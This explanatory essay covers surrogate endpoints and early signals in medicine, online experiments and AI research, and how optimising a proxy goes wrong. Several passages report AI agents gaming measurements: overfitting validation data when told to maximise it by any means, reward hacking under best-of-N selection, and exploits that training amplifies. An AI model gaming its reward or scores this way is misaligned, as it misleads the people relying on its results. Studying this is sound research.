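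Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 1 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure cuts the risk of stroke by 2.5%, and that the prediction interval extends 10 percentage points on either side of the predicted reduction. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 mm Hg should cut strokes by 7.5%, but the interval runs from a 2.5% increase to a 17.5% reduction. At 4 mm Hg, the predicted reduction is 10% and the interval just reaches zero, so the threshold is 4 mm Hg. Researchers testing a new drug would want its effect on blood pressure to exceed 4 mm Hg by more than their own trial's margin of error.

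The threshold accounts for how closely the effects follow the line and how precisely researchers have estimated the line. It is in the surrogate's units, so doctors can compare it with what drugs achieve. If no drug for a disease can reach the threshold, the surrogate is of little use there, even if its R² is fairly high.

### Why a new class of drug needs new evidence

A surrogate can look perfect in one class of drugs and still give the wrong answer for another. Imagine that a company tests ten versions of the invented heart drug. They differ only in how many patients they work for, and each adds the same 5 points of off-target risk. If p is the share of all patients who go from many extra beats to few, the change in the risk of death, in percentage points, is

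β = 5 − 3p

The ten results lie exactly on this line, so the trial-level R² is 1. For a drug from another class that lacks the off-target effect, the true relation is β = −3p. The company's line would overstate this drug's risk by 5 points and lead researchers to reject a treatment that saves lives. Conversely, a line fitted to drugs without the effect would lead them to approve drugs that have it.

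Researchers can partly guard against off-target effects by including several drug classes in the analysis. If these effects differ between classes, the results will scatter around the regression line, the prediction interval will widen, and the threshold will rise. But a drug that works in a new way may have an off-target effect unlike any in the earlier trials, as torcetrapib probably did.

Prentice had made the same point in 1989 by defining a surrogate only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but hardly in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Measuring how much people smoke could help researchers compare education programmes for preventing lung cancer, but would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent it in smokers.

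### The surrogate index

Economists often have several early measurements, none of them good enough on its own. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026) combines such measurements into a forecast of the outcome.

They start with two sets of data. One is an experiment, which records who received the treatment and the early measurements, but not the long-term outcome. The other is a set of ordinary records, which contains the early measurements and the outcome, but not the treatment. From the records, researchers estimate the average outcome Y for people with early measurements S and background characteristics X:

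μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This forecast is the surrogate index. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and the estimated long-term effect is

effect = average μ(S, X) in the treated group − average μ(S, X) in the control group

The calculation is simple if the forecast is a weighted sum. Suppose researchers want to know how smaller classes affect high-school graduation, but have only test scores. In the records, each extra point in mathematics is associated with a chance of graduating that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.6 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points.

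The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- The treated and control groups are comparable, given the background characteristics. Random assignment ensures this.
- Prentice's criterion holds for the early measurements taken together, so that the treatment tells researchers nothing more about the outcome once they know S and X.
- People with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the records as in the experiment.

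Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results they already knew. They hid the long-term outcomes for one site, Riverside, and hid who had received the training at three others, which served as the ordinary records. Using only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. Their estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate made from the long-term outcomes.

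This result is encouraging for one kind of programme. Athey and colleagues accept that readers may doubt the second assumption in any single application, and researchers with only the two data sets can't test it, because neither records both the treatment and the outcome. They therefore propose a shared library of indices that have matched known long-term results, so that a researcher evaluating a new job-training programme could use one that had worked for similar programmes.

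Adding more early measurements makes it more plausible that they capture every route from the treatment to the outcome. It may not help with hidden causes that affect both the measurements and the outcome, like the scars in the earlier heart example. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such causes lead researchers to overestimate long-term effects. On a website, free time could be such a cause, since people with plenty of it click more this week and are also more likely to still visit next year.

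### Evidence from online experiments

Medical researchers seldom have more than a few dozen trials of similar treatments. Large internet companies run over 10,000 experiments a year, in which they randomly show some users a changed version of their product. Most of these experiments last only a few weeks, but the companies care about results over months or years, so, like drug developers, they need short-term measures that predict long-term results.

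In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a surrogate index using 200 Netflix experiments on personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 altered versions. They built the index from the first 14 days of data and compared the effects estimated from it with those measured after 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a significant effect. Most changes had no significant effect on either measure, so much of this agreement was easy to achieve.

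The results for successful changes are more informative. Of the changes that Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days. It would have approved 65% of all the changes with such a benefit, and none that were significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would still gain from the shorter tests. It would have to run about 53% more of them to make up for the missed successes, but cutting the length from two months to two weeks leaves room for up to four times as many.

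Netflix had an unusually easy case. The index predicted a 63-day average from the first 14 days of the same measure, so the surrogate already covered more than a fifth of the days in the outcome. Netflix also had to wait only about two months to see the outcome, while it can take years to find out whether a drug or a research idea works.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run. The exceptions tended to involve pricing, aggressive efforts to raise revenue, and the quality of content. For example, Facebook users whose feeds had weaker filters against clickbait and similar content were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts agreed that a surrogate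 generally works well only within one class of experiment, so an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading when applied to changes to ranking.

One participant gave an example of what happens when a team starts aiming at the surrogate. In past experiments, changes that raised activity on day 7 might also have raised it on day 60. A team could then send all users a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone like the product more.

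Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses to check surrogates before teams rely on them. Of six uses that they report, four ended with a surrogate in service, in one case after a correction. In the other two, every candidate failed. (The researchers altered the exact figures for confidentiality but say that the relative sizes are right.)

One of the successes was a model that predicts which customers will fail to pay, which Meta otherwise learns only after 60 days or more. The model was imprecise about individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, its estimated effects accounted for 82% of the variation in the true effects and had the right sign in 23 of the 27. The breast cancer marker showed the opposite pattern. The model was still poor at predicting the size of an effect in a new experiment, so Meta uses it to decide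 whether a change helps or hurts, but not to estimate by how much.

The failures included three ways of estimating how many accounts on a messaging service were scams. Each had to match the judgement of expert reviewers, who had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts. Many of the labelled accounts came from a queue of flagged accounts, and the best-known candidate agreed well with the experts on the labelled sample. When Darmon and colleagues reweighted that sample to resemble all accounts, the share of scams fell from 32% to about 3%, and the three candidates caught only 17%, 32% and 30% of them. Checking a surrogate only on cases that are already labelled can therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

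The surrogate in the other failure is closer to an intermediate reward, because a team wanted to use it to train a model that personalises advertisements. Darmon and colleagues rejected all the candidates, and Meta did not deploy the model.

### When hundreds of experiments are too few

Trial-level comparisons can also mislead because researchers usually measure the surrogate and the outcome on the same people. If the treated group in an experiment happens to contain more enthusiastic customers, both measures will look better, even if the treatment did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make the effects on the two measures appear to move together. Sigerson and colleagues explain that if you shuffle users at random into fake treatment groups, the fake effects will still be correlated.

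One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random and measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and on the outcome in the other, so that the chance errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Another is to estimate the shared error and subtract it.

Provenzano (*The Noise Is the Signal*, 2026) found that subtracting the shared error can make it harder for a company to choose the best of many surrogates. In one illustration, surrogate A has a true association of 1.0 with the outcome and a shared error of 1.0, while B has 0.8 and 0.4. The estimates are 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B before the correction, and 1.0 and 0.8 after it. The correction is exact, but it shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the random noise in the estimates, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the two surrogates as reliably as before.

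The result depends on better surrogates also having more shared error. They tended to in the data Provenzano used, which covered 262 experiments and 69 candidate surrogates at the online retailer Zalando. The correction may help in other data. More generally, a large archive of experiments can contain little information. At Zalando, only about 10% of the variation in the measured long-term effects was real, and a few experiments had such large effects on the surrogates that, for a typical candidate, all 262 provided about as much information as ten.

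### What no amount of data can establish

Computers can also search for a surrogate directly. Margueritte and colleagues developed methods that learn a formula f(S) from early measurements. Researchers can then use the formula's value in a trial as if it were the outcome. They rejected the surrogate index for this purpose because it includes patients' background characteristics, which are not usually acceptable in a clinical endpoint because a treatment can't change them and a company could use them to manipulate the result.

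They also warn that researchers can't estimate most of the criteria in the literature from any amount of data. An ideal criterion would require that the patients whose surrogate improves most are also those whose outcome improves most. Because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, even infinitely many randomised trials would not show whether a surrogate meets this criterion.

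Average effects can be estimated, but matching a single average is far too easy. If a drug cuts the risk of death by 1 point and raises the average heart rate by 5 beats a minute, then heart rate divided by −5 matches the drug's effect on deaths perfectly. So would any other measurement that the drug changes, after suitable rescaling. Margueritte and colleagues therefore look for a formula whose effect matches the outcome's effect separately in many kinds of patient. They minimise

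E[(τ_Y(X) − τ_f(X))²]

where τ_Y(X) is the treatment's average effect on the outcome among patients with characteristics X, and τ_f(X) is its average effect on the formula. In simulations and in data from one real experiment, their best method predicted effects on the outcome better than established methods did. It still relies on Prentice's criterion, so it offers no protection against an off-target effect that none of the early measurements reflect.

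### The record a builder of idea generators would need

To validate an early signal, a builder would need a record of many past ideas, showing how much each one changed both the early signal and the final outcome relative to the same standard method. Studies that compare small training runs with full-scale ones provide part of this record, though a good full-scale run is not yet a finding that others can use.

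Darmon and colleagues treat results from fewer than five past settings as unreliable, consider ten enough for a reasonably stable line, and recommend extra allowance for uncertainty when there are fewer than about 30. According to Sigerson and colleagues, combining several early signals into an index requires at least as many completed ideas as signals, and usually many more. The Zalando archive suggests treating all of these numbers as minimums. The record should also cover the kinds of idea the generator is likely to propose, since a signal that works for changes to the learning rate may fail for a new architecture.

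Laboratories tend to follow up only the ideas that scored well early, which leaves them with little evidence on whether a bad early score predicts a bad final result. Online companies have a similar problem because they stop experiments that start badly. The builder of a research reward could avoid this by choosing some ideas for follow-up at random, whatever their early score. The final test should also use different data and fresh training runs, so that the same luck does not improve both results.

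Following up a random 1% of the roughly 8,700 ideas in Si and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run would have required about 87 long-term tests. These could easily have cost more than the run itself, and the results would have arrived long after it finished. A builder would therefore have to start collecting the record well before training a generator on the signal.

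## What changes when a generator is trained on the signal?

A drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial, whereas an idea generator proposes hundreds or thousands of ideas and adapts to their scores. As a result, a signal flaw that would probably never affect a trial of one drug can determine which ideas are kept.

Drug companies also search when they screen large numbers of compounds before giving any to patients. Their screening record is in some ways a closer guide to research rewards than their record in trials is.

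### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

People often call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

The simplest problem is selection on noise. A score reflects partly merit and partly luck, so the idea with the highest score has probably had more than its share of luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI agents that entered old machine-learning competitions. The agents chose their final entry by its score on validation data, which is set aside for comparing models. In earlier experiments, choosing by the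 score on the hidden test data instead raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of the entries with the best validation scores had benefited from a lucky split of the data, and others from bugs that inflated their scores.

A relationship can also break down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Suppose a research generator looks for models that learn as much as possible in 25 minutes. Among models of ordinary size, the ones that learn faster may also be better after a month of training. But if the generator keeps shrinking the model, it will reach models that learn very quickly and then stop improving. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar pattern in systems that write many answers and keep the one with the highest predicted quality. The prediction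 is a good guide when there are few answers, but with very many, the system reaches answers unlike those it learned to predict quality from.

Causal error means acting on a correlation without knowing what produces it. For example, smooth loss curves might correlate with success at full scale among past training methods because stable training causes both. A generator rewarded for smooth curves could average the loss over more steps before plotting it, which would smooth the curve without making training more stable.

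The adversarial mechanism needs a second party that responds to the measure. In a well-known story that may not be true, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, deliberately produced a similar effect. They gave AI research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score on it by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never seen. An agent needs no hostile motive to behave like this. The instruction and the access were enough here, and in training a reward for the score can replace the instruction.

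Most of the medical failures described earlier were causal, including those in which a drug had an off-target effect. The other three mechanisms are much less likely to matter in trials of a single drug, because nobody is picking the drug that happened to score best out of a thousand or adjusting the molecule after each measurement.

### When more optimisation starts to do harm

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal, and gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it less and less. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, the true reward ended below its peak. In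 the rest, it was highest when the pressure was greatest. The figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often research rewards backfire, but the experiments show that optimising an imperfect proxy often does not cause this decline.

They explain the declines with geometry. Each way of behaving corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction through that solid, and θ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. As training moves the agent in the proxy's direction, the true reward also rises if θ is less than 90°. Eventually the agent reaches a face and can go no further that way. Training then pushes it along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower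 the true reward.

This gives a condition for when the danger begins. The true reward can't fall as long as

proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour ≥ sin θ × the steepest possible gain

If θ is 30°, the right-hand side is half of the steepest gain, so the agent is safe while the proxy improves at no less than half its fastest rate. If θ is 60°, the agent is safe only above 87% of that rate. The danger therefore starts sooner with a worse proxy, and slowing progress on the proxy is a warning sign.

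Stopping at that point prevented every decline in the experiments, but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of world. The loss is this large because the rule guards against the least favourable true reward within the angle. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, which the builder of a research reward could hardly estimate without some final outcomes.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that if the qualities a proxy measures compete for resources with those it leaves out, maximising the proxy eventually drives every unmeasured quality to its minimum. Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

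A numerical example from the same paper shows when this is worse than doing nothing. Relabelled for research, the example has two qualities, speed x and reliability y, and the total value is x + y. Limited effort means that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A generator rewarded only for speed goes to x = 4.25 and y = 0. The total therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the existing method had 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it had only 2 of each.

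The harm thus depends on how good the unmeasured qualities were at the start. Training can do more harm when the generator starts from a method that researchers have refined for years than when it starts from a rough first attempt.

The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied systems that draw many samples and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. It reports cases where the true reward fell as soon as selection began, and others where it fell or stayed flat at first, then rose sharply with many more samples. Testing only two or three levels of optimisation may therefore mislead a builder about the others.

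### What a better signal is worth

A short calculation shows how much selection on noise costs. Suppose that the early signal and the true value both follow normal distributions across ideas, with a correlation of r between them. Measure both in standard deviations from the average idea. An idea with a signal of s then has an expected true value of r × s, so the best-scoring of N ideas has an expected true value of

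r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

If scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 100 ideas is expected to score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and true value (r) is 0.5, that idea's true value is expected to be only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, so half of its apparent lead was luck.

| Ideas | Average top score | Expected true value at r = 0.3 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 0.6 |
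|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

In this model, selecting from more ideas always helps, even with a poor signal, but each additional idea adds less. With 100 ideas, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the expected value from 1.25 to 1.50. Reaching 1.50 at r = 0.5 would take about 450 ideas. When the signal is weaker, the same increase in r is equivalent to adding even more ideas. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as increasing the number of ideas from 100 to about 1,400.

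In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) applied the same kind of model to drug discovery. They call r the predictive validity of a screening test, and they calculated the chance that a compound that passes the test is good. When good compounds are rare, raising r by 0.1 often increased that chance more than testing ten times as many compounds did. When r was very low, even testing several orders of magnitude more compounds made little difference. The comparison depends on the measure used. By expected value, for example, testing ten times as many ideas at r = 0.5 helps slightly more than raising r by 0.1.

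Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation, even though chemists became able to make hundreds of times as many compounds and test each one far more cheaply. To explain this, Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity declined because good disease models led to good treatments, and researchers then moved on to diseases for which they had only poor models. This is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that researchers can seldom measure predictive validity directly, because hardly any of the compounds that fail a screen reach patients.

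In a later paper, *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues compare two periods of antibacterial drug research. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets but found less. The periods also differed in other ways, including how many easy discoveries remained, but a better test in the earlier period could plausibly account for much of the difference in results.

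Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, where a tenth of compounds were good and each test passed a tenth, one test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good compound for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 found one for every 70, and a larger share of the compounds that passed were bad. A second test can even worsen the selection if it largely repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly. Builders of research rewards face that risk when they combine several benchmarks that measure much the same skill.

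### Rare ideas that exploit the measurement

So far, luck has been spread evenly over all ideas. Now suppose that 1% of ideas exploit a flaw in the measurement. These ideas score 4 standard deviations above average, but their true value is average, which is zero on this scale. Among the other ideas, the signal's correlation with true value is 0.5.

The chance that a batch of N ideas contains at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. For a batch of 10, this is about 10%, so the best-scoring idea is usually honest. A batch of 1,000 contains about ten exploits, and an honest idea scores above 4 in only about 3% of such batches, so the best-scoring idea is almost always an exploit.

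| Ideas in the batch | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected true value of the top idea | The same without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.07 | 1.62 |

The expected true value peaks at about 0.77 with a batch of 20 to 25 ideas and then falls. If exploits are ten times rarer, it still falls, but only once batches are roughly ten times as large.

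Chemists have seen this happen with docking software, which estimates how well a molecule would fit into a protein. Researchers use it to choose which molecules to make and test. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked collections of up to 1.7 billion molecules. A few molecules got excellent scores because of errors in the software. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, more than 98 of the top 100 were in a chemical form that the software had got wrong.

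Lyu and colleagues work through the example of an error that affects 0.001% of molecules. A library of a million contains 10 such molecules, which would take up 10% of a list of 100 to test. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to fill the list 100 times over.

They also explain why ordinary checks miss these errors. Chemists test docking software on known molecules before a large screen, which would reveal a common error but would probably miss a rare one. Validating a research signal has the same limit. If one idea in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a record of 100 past ideas has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The signal could then pass a careful check and still fail in the first large batch.

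Training on the signal makes exploits a bigger problem than selection alone does. Choosing the best of N can return only something that the original generator would have produced. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether this selection finds an exploit depends on how common the exploit is and how many ideas one draws. Reinforcement learning changes how common it is. If each update doubles the odds of an exploit relative to other ideas, seven updates raise its share from 1% to 56%, and even a batch of 10 will almost certainly contain several. Training can also make a generator's ideas more alike, which leaves fewer alternatives to an exploit in each batch.

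If 1% of ideas are exploits, a batch of 128, the size Si and colleagues used in each round of reinforcement learning, has a 72% chance of containing at least one. A generator would therefore probably produce an exploit in the first or second of their 68 rounds, and training in the remaining rounds would make that exploit more common.

### The case for a fast, imperfect reward

Early signals may be better in practice than these calculations suggest, because the harm depends on what people do with the winning idea. A failed drug can kill patients, and even a harmless failure is expensive. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the predictive validity of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters those trials. A failed idea for training a small language model may use only 25 minutes of computing. If researchers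 test the winner properly before anyone relies on it, an exploit wastes that test and does little other damage.

That requires a later test and enough money to run it. The early experiment must also be safe in itself, which it may not be in biology, for example. Failures do more damage when a company puts an idea straight into a product, or when other researchers build on a false result before anyone checks it.

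Research also has very uneven rewards. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough, the rest are worthless, and choosing by an early signal triples the odds of picking a breakthrough. About three of every 1,000 chosen ideas will then be breakthroughs, and the other 997 will fail. Doctors could not accept that record for drugs they were already prescribing, but a laboratory might be delighted with it. The laboratory must still be able to recognise the three, and the signal must select for breakthroughs in particular. A signal that ranks small, reliable improvements highly could correlate well with value overall and still place the most original ideas near the bottom.

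Docking studies also offer some support for large searches. Lyu and colleagues found that, apart from the artefacts at the very top, scores kept improving as the library grew. These artefacts had almost disappeared below the top 100,000 molecules, so chemists could avoid most of them by also testing molecules from further down the list. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against the same protein. In laboratory tests, the larger screen yielded molecules that bound more strongly, though the researchers tested only 34 from the smaller one. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several other studies suggesting that larger libraries give better results.

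AI research agents can also overfit less than one might fear. Bertran and colleagues had agents search for better models on eight datasets, repeatedly using scores on the same validation data. Another model then summarised each winning strategy in a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and a fresh agent had to rebuild the model from only the note and the training data. The rebuilt models mostly matched the originals, even with 32 tokens. A note that short can hold a choice of architecture and a few settings, but hardly the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so most of the improvement must have been real. When the agents had deliberately exploited the validation data, their advantage disappeared in the rebuilt models.

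This is good evidence that agents can reuse a validation set many times without merely selecting on noise. But the validation data and the unseen data came from the same source, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better score leads to a model that people will find useful. Hambardzumyan and colleagues likewise traced the apparent overfitting in earlier systems mainly to noisy evaluation. After they fixed the data splits and hid the answers from the agents, test results kept improving with longer searches.

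The strongest argument for early signals is speed, because gains can build on one another. Suppose a laboratory has time for either one round of 100 ideas judged by their final outcomes, or ten rounds of 100 judged by an early signal with r = 0.3. With final outcomes, the laboratory would find the best idea in the batch, which has an expected value of 2.51. One round judged by the early signal yields 0.75 on average, but if each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, ten rounds yield 7.5.

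| Method | Total gain |
|---|---|
| One round on the final outcome | 2.5 |
| Ten rounds on the signal, r stays at 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Ten rounds, each winner also does 0.5 of unmeasured harm | 2.5 |
| Ten rounds, r falls by 29% each round | 2.5 |
| Ten rounds, r halves each round | 1.5 |

The gains add up only if each new batch varies as much around the latest winner as the first batch did around the original method, and if the improvements do not overlap. If two ideas remove the same training bottleneck, using both helps little more than using one.

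r stays constant only if the signal is as informative about the tenth round's ideas as about the first's. Manheim and Garrabrant give a reason to doubt this. They imagine students who take two tests whose scores are correlated, partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains everyone in that skill, the remaining differences between students have other causes, and the correlation between the tests will probably fall. Training a generator may likewise use up the improvements that raise both the signal and the true value. Ideas in later rounds would then differ mostly in ways that affect only one of the two.

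How quickly r falls can matter more than where it starts. If r stays at 0.3, running 100 rounds instead of ten gives a laboratory ten times the gain. But if r halves each round, the total gain never exceeds 1.5, however many rounds the laboratory runs. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a builder would have to follow up ideas from later rounds as well as from the first.

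## Do small or early experiments predict results at full scale?

Developers can usually afford to train their largest language model only once, so they choose its data and training method by experimenting on smaller models. This has taught them much about how well small-scale results predict full-scale ones. In most of this work nobody trained a generator on the early results, so it shows how well those results predict before optimisation distorts them.

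### Three ways to make an experiment cheaper

Researchers can cut the cost of an experiment by replacing the model, the treatment or the outcome. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* describes what each replacement puts at risk.

Results from a smaller model, or one trained on less text, may lack external validity, meaning that they may not hold in other settings. A new training method can really help a model with 100 million parameters (weights) and do nothing for one with 100 billion.

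If researchers substitute a treatment that takes fewer resources, the experiment may measure something other than what they wanted to know, which is a problem of construct validity. For example, researchers often estimate how much private text a model memorises during its main training by training a finished model on that text several times. Models memorise more from repeated passes than from a single one, so these experiments tend to overestimate the privacy risk.

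Some researchers estimate a benchmark score from a small sample of its questions, which saves compute but carries the same risk. These estimates fail for the best-performing models, which are the ones developers most want to identify.

Si and colleagues used a reward that substituted a smaller model for the full-scale one and a proxy measure for the outcome of interest. A longer run on a bigger model would test only whether the smaller model was a good substitute.

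Small runs cannot confirm that a result will hold at large scale, however many there are. Two methods can perform identically in every model up to 100 million parameters and differ at a billion, and only a run at the larger size would show the difference. The problem is worst for abilities that appear only above a certain size, because every smaller model scores at chance, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

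Even where there is a trend, the forecast depends on the curve that researchers assume. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compares two curves that were fitted to the same small models and then used to predict larger models' loss on a word-prediction test. The curve that lets the loss fall towards zero was wrong by 22% on average, while the curve that allows for a minimum loss no model can go below was wrong by 6%. On a second family of models, trained on text with duplicates removed, the errors were 22% and 10%.

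### Forecasting the loss of one method

Small experiments are most reliable for predicting the loss of larger models trained in the same way. *Validity Threats* cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports similar success with models of particle-physics data. The researchers fitted a curve to small runs, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the computing power of the largest small run. Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss.

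Forecasts from very small models are less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a curve to the loss of models with 14 and 30 million parameters. The curve's typical error was 5% on those models and about 8% on models 2 to 20 times larger.

Language-model loss falls very slowly as computing power grows, so an error of a few per cent in a loss forecast can matter. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computing power needed to reach it. By the same arithmetic, an error of 1% is equivalent to about 20% of the training budget, and most laboratories would welcome an idea that saved that much. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough for planning a training run but too rough for choosing between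 two ideas. Some of the error cancels when researchers compare ideas using the same kind of curve, but they need to test how much.

Small models are also harder to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights). From the results, they tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. They found no usable trend with 4 combinations at each size, and 16 were still too few. The trend was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256.

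Good settings are rarer in small models. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings brought the smallest model within 0.1 bits per character of its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million parameters. Trying four random combinations therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Similarly, a generator that gives each idea a single small run may reject a good idea because the standard settings don't suit it, and the rejection will look like evidence against the idea.

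### Choosing between datasets

A research reward has to rank ideas, and the most thorough tests of whether small experiments rank options correctly concern the choice of training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text. For each pair of collections, it checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at a billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better collection in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

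If the scores follow a normal distribution, 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between the early signal and the final result, much higher than the 0.3 to 0.6 used earlier to illustrate selection. But the larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, and the final result was performance on multiple-choice benchmarks, which is only an indirect measure of whether people find a model useful.

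Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from models of several sizes. None led to better choices for the same computing power than ranking the collections at one small size.

How well small models predicted full-scale results depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted the results with a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the full run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions much better than guesses came from partly trained versions of the full-size models. Several benchmarks became more predictable when the researchers scored the small models by the probability they gave to the right answer instead of by the share of questions they got right. A small model may give the right answer steadily more probability long before it picks that answer, and a count of right answers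 misses that improvement.

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset, which is common practice because it seems fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, since developers tune a large model's settings to suit the data they choose. In more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets, they compared the dataset rankings from small models with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset.

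At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of one dataset that differed only in how strictly the researchers removed repeated text. When they trained the small models at much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to ranking about 78% of pairs correctly. This "modest" result is therefore close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues describe as a strong baseline. A correlation of 0.92 corresponds to about 88%, so lowering the learning rate removed nearly half of the errors without a larger model.

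A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on the validation data is roughly

change in loss ≈ −η × (g_v · g) + ½ η² × (gᵀHg)

Here g and g_v are the gradients of the loss, or its directions of steepest increase, on the training and validation data, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how much a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data. It dominates when η is small, but at larger η the curvature term can outweigh it and reverse the ranking of two datasets.

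A very low learning rate leaves the small model far short of what it could learn, so the best early signal here came from models too weak to be useful. An experiment can predict the result of a full-scale run well without closely resembling it. Wang and colleagues regard the low learning rate as a stopgap and would prefer to tune the data and the training settings together. They tested it only on models of up to a billion parameters, with a single pass through the data.

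### Do faster optimisers stay faster?

An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of training data into a change in a model's weights. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models. Inventors of new optimisers have often reported training small models up to twice as fast as with AdamW, so optimisers are a good test of whether ideas for improving training still work at larger scale.

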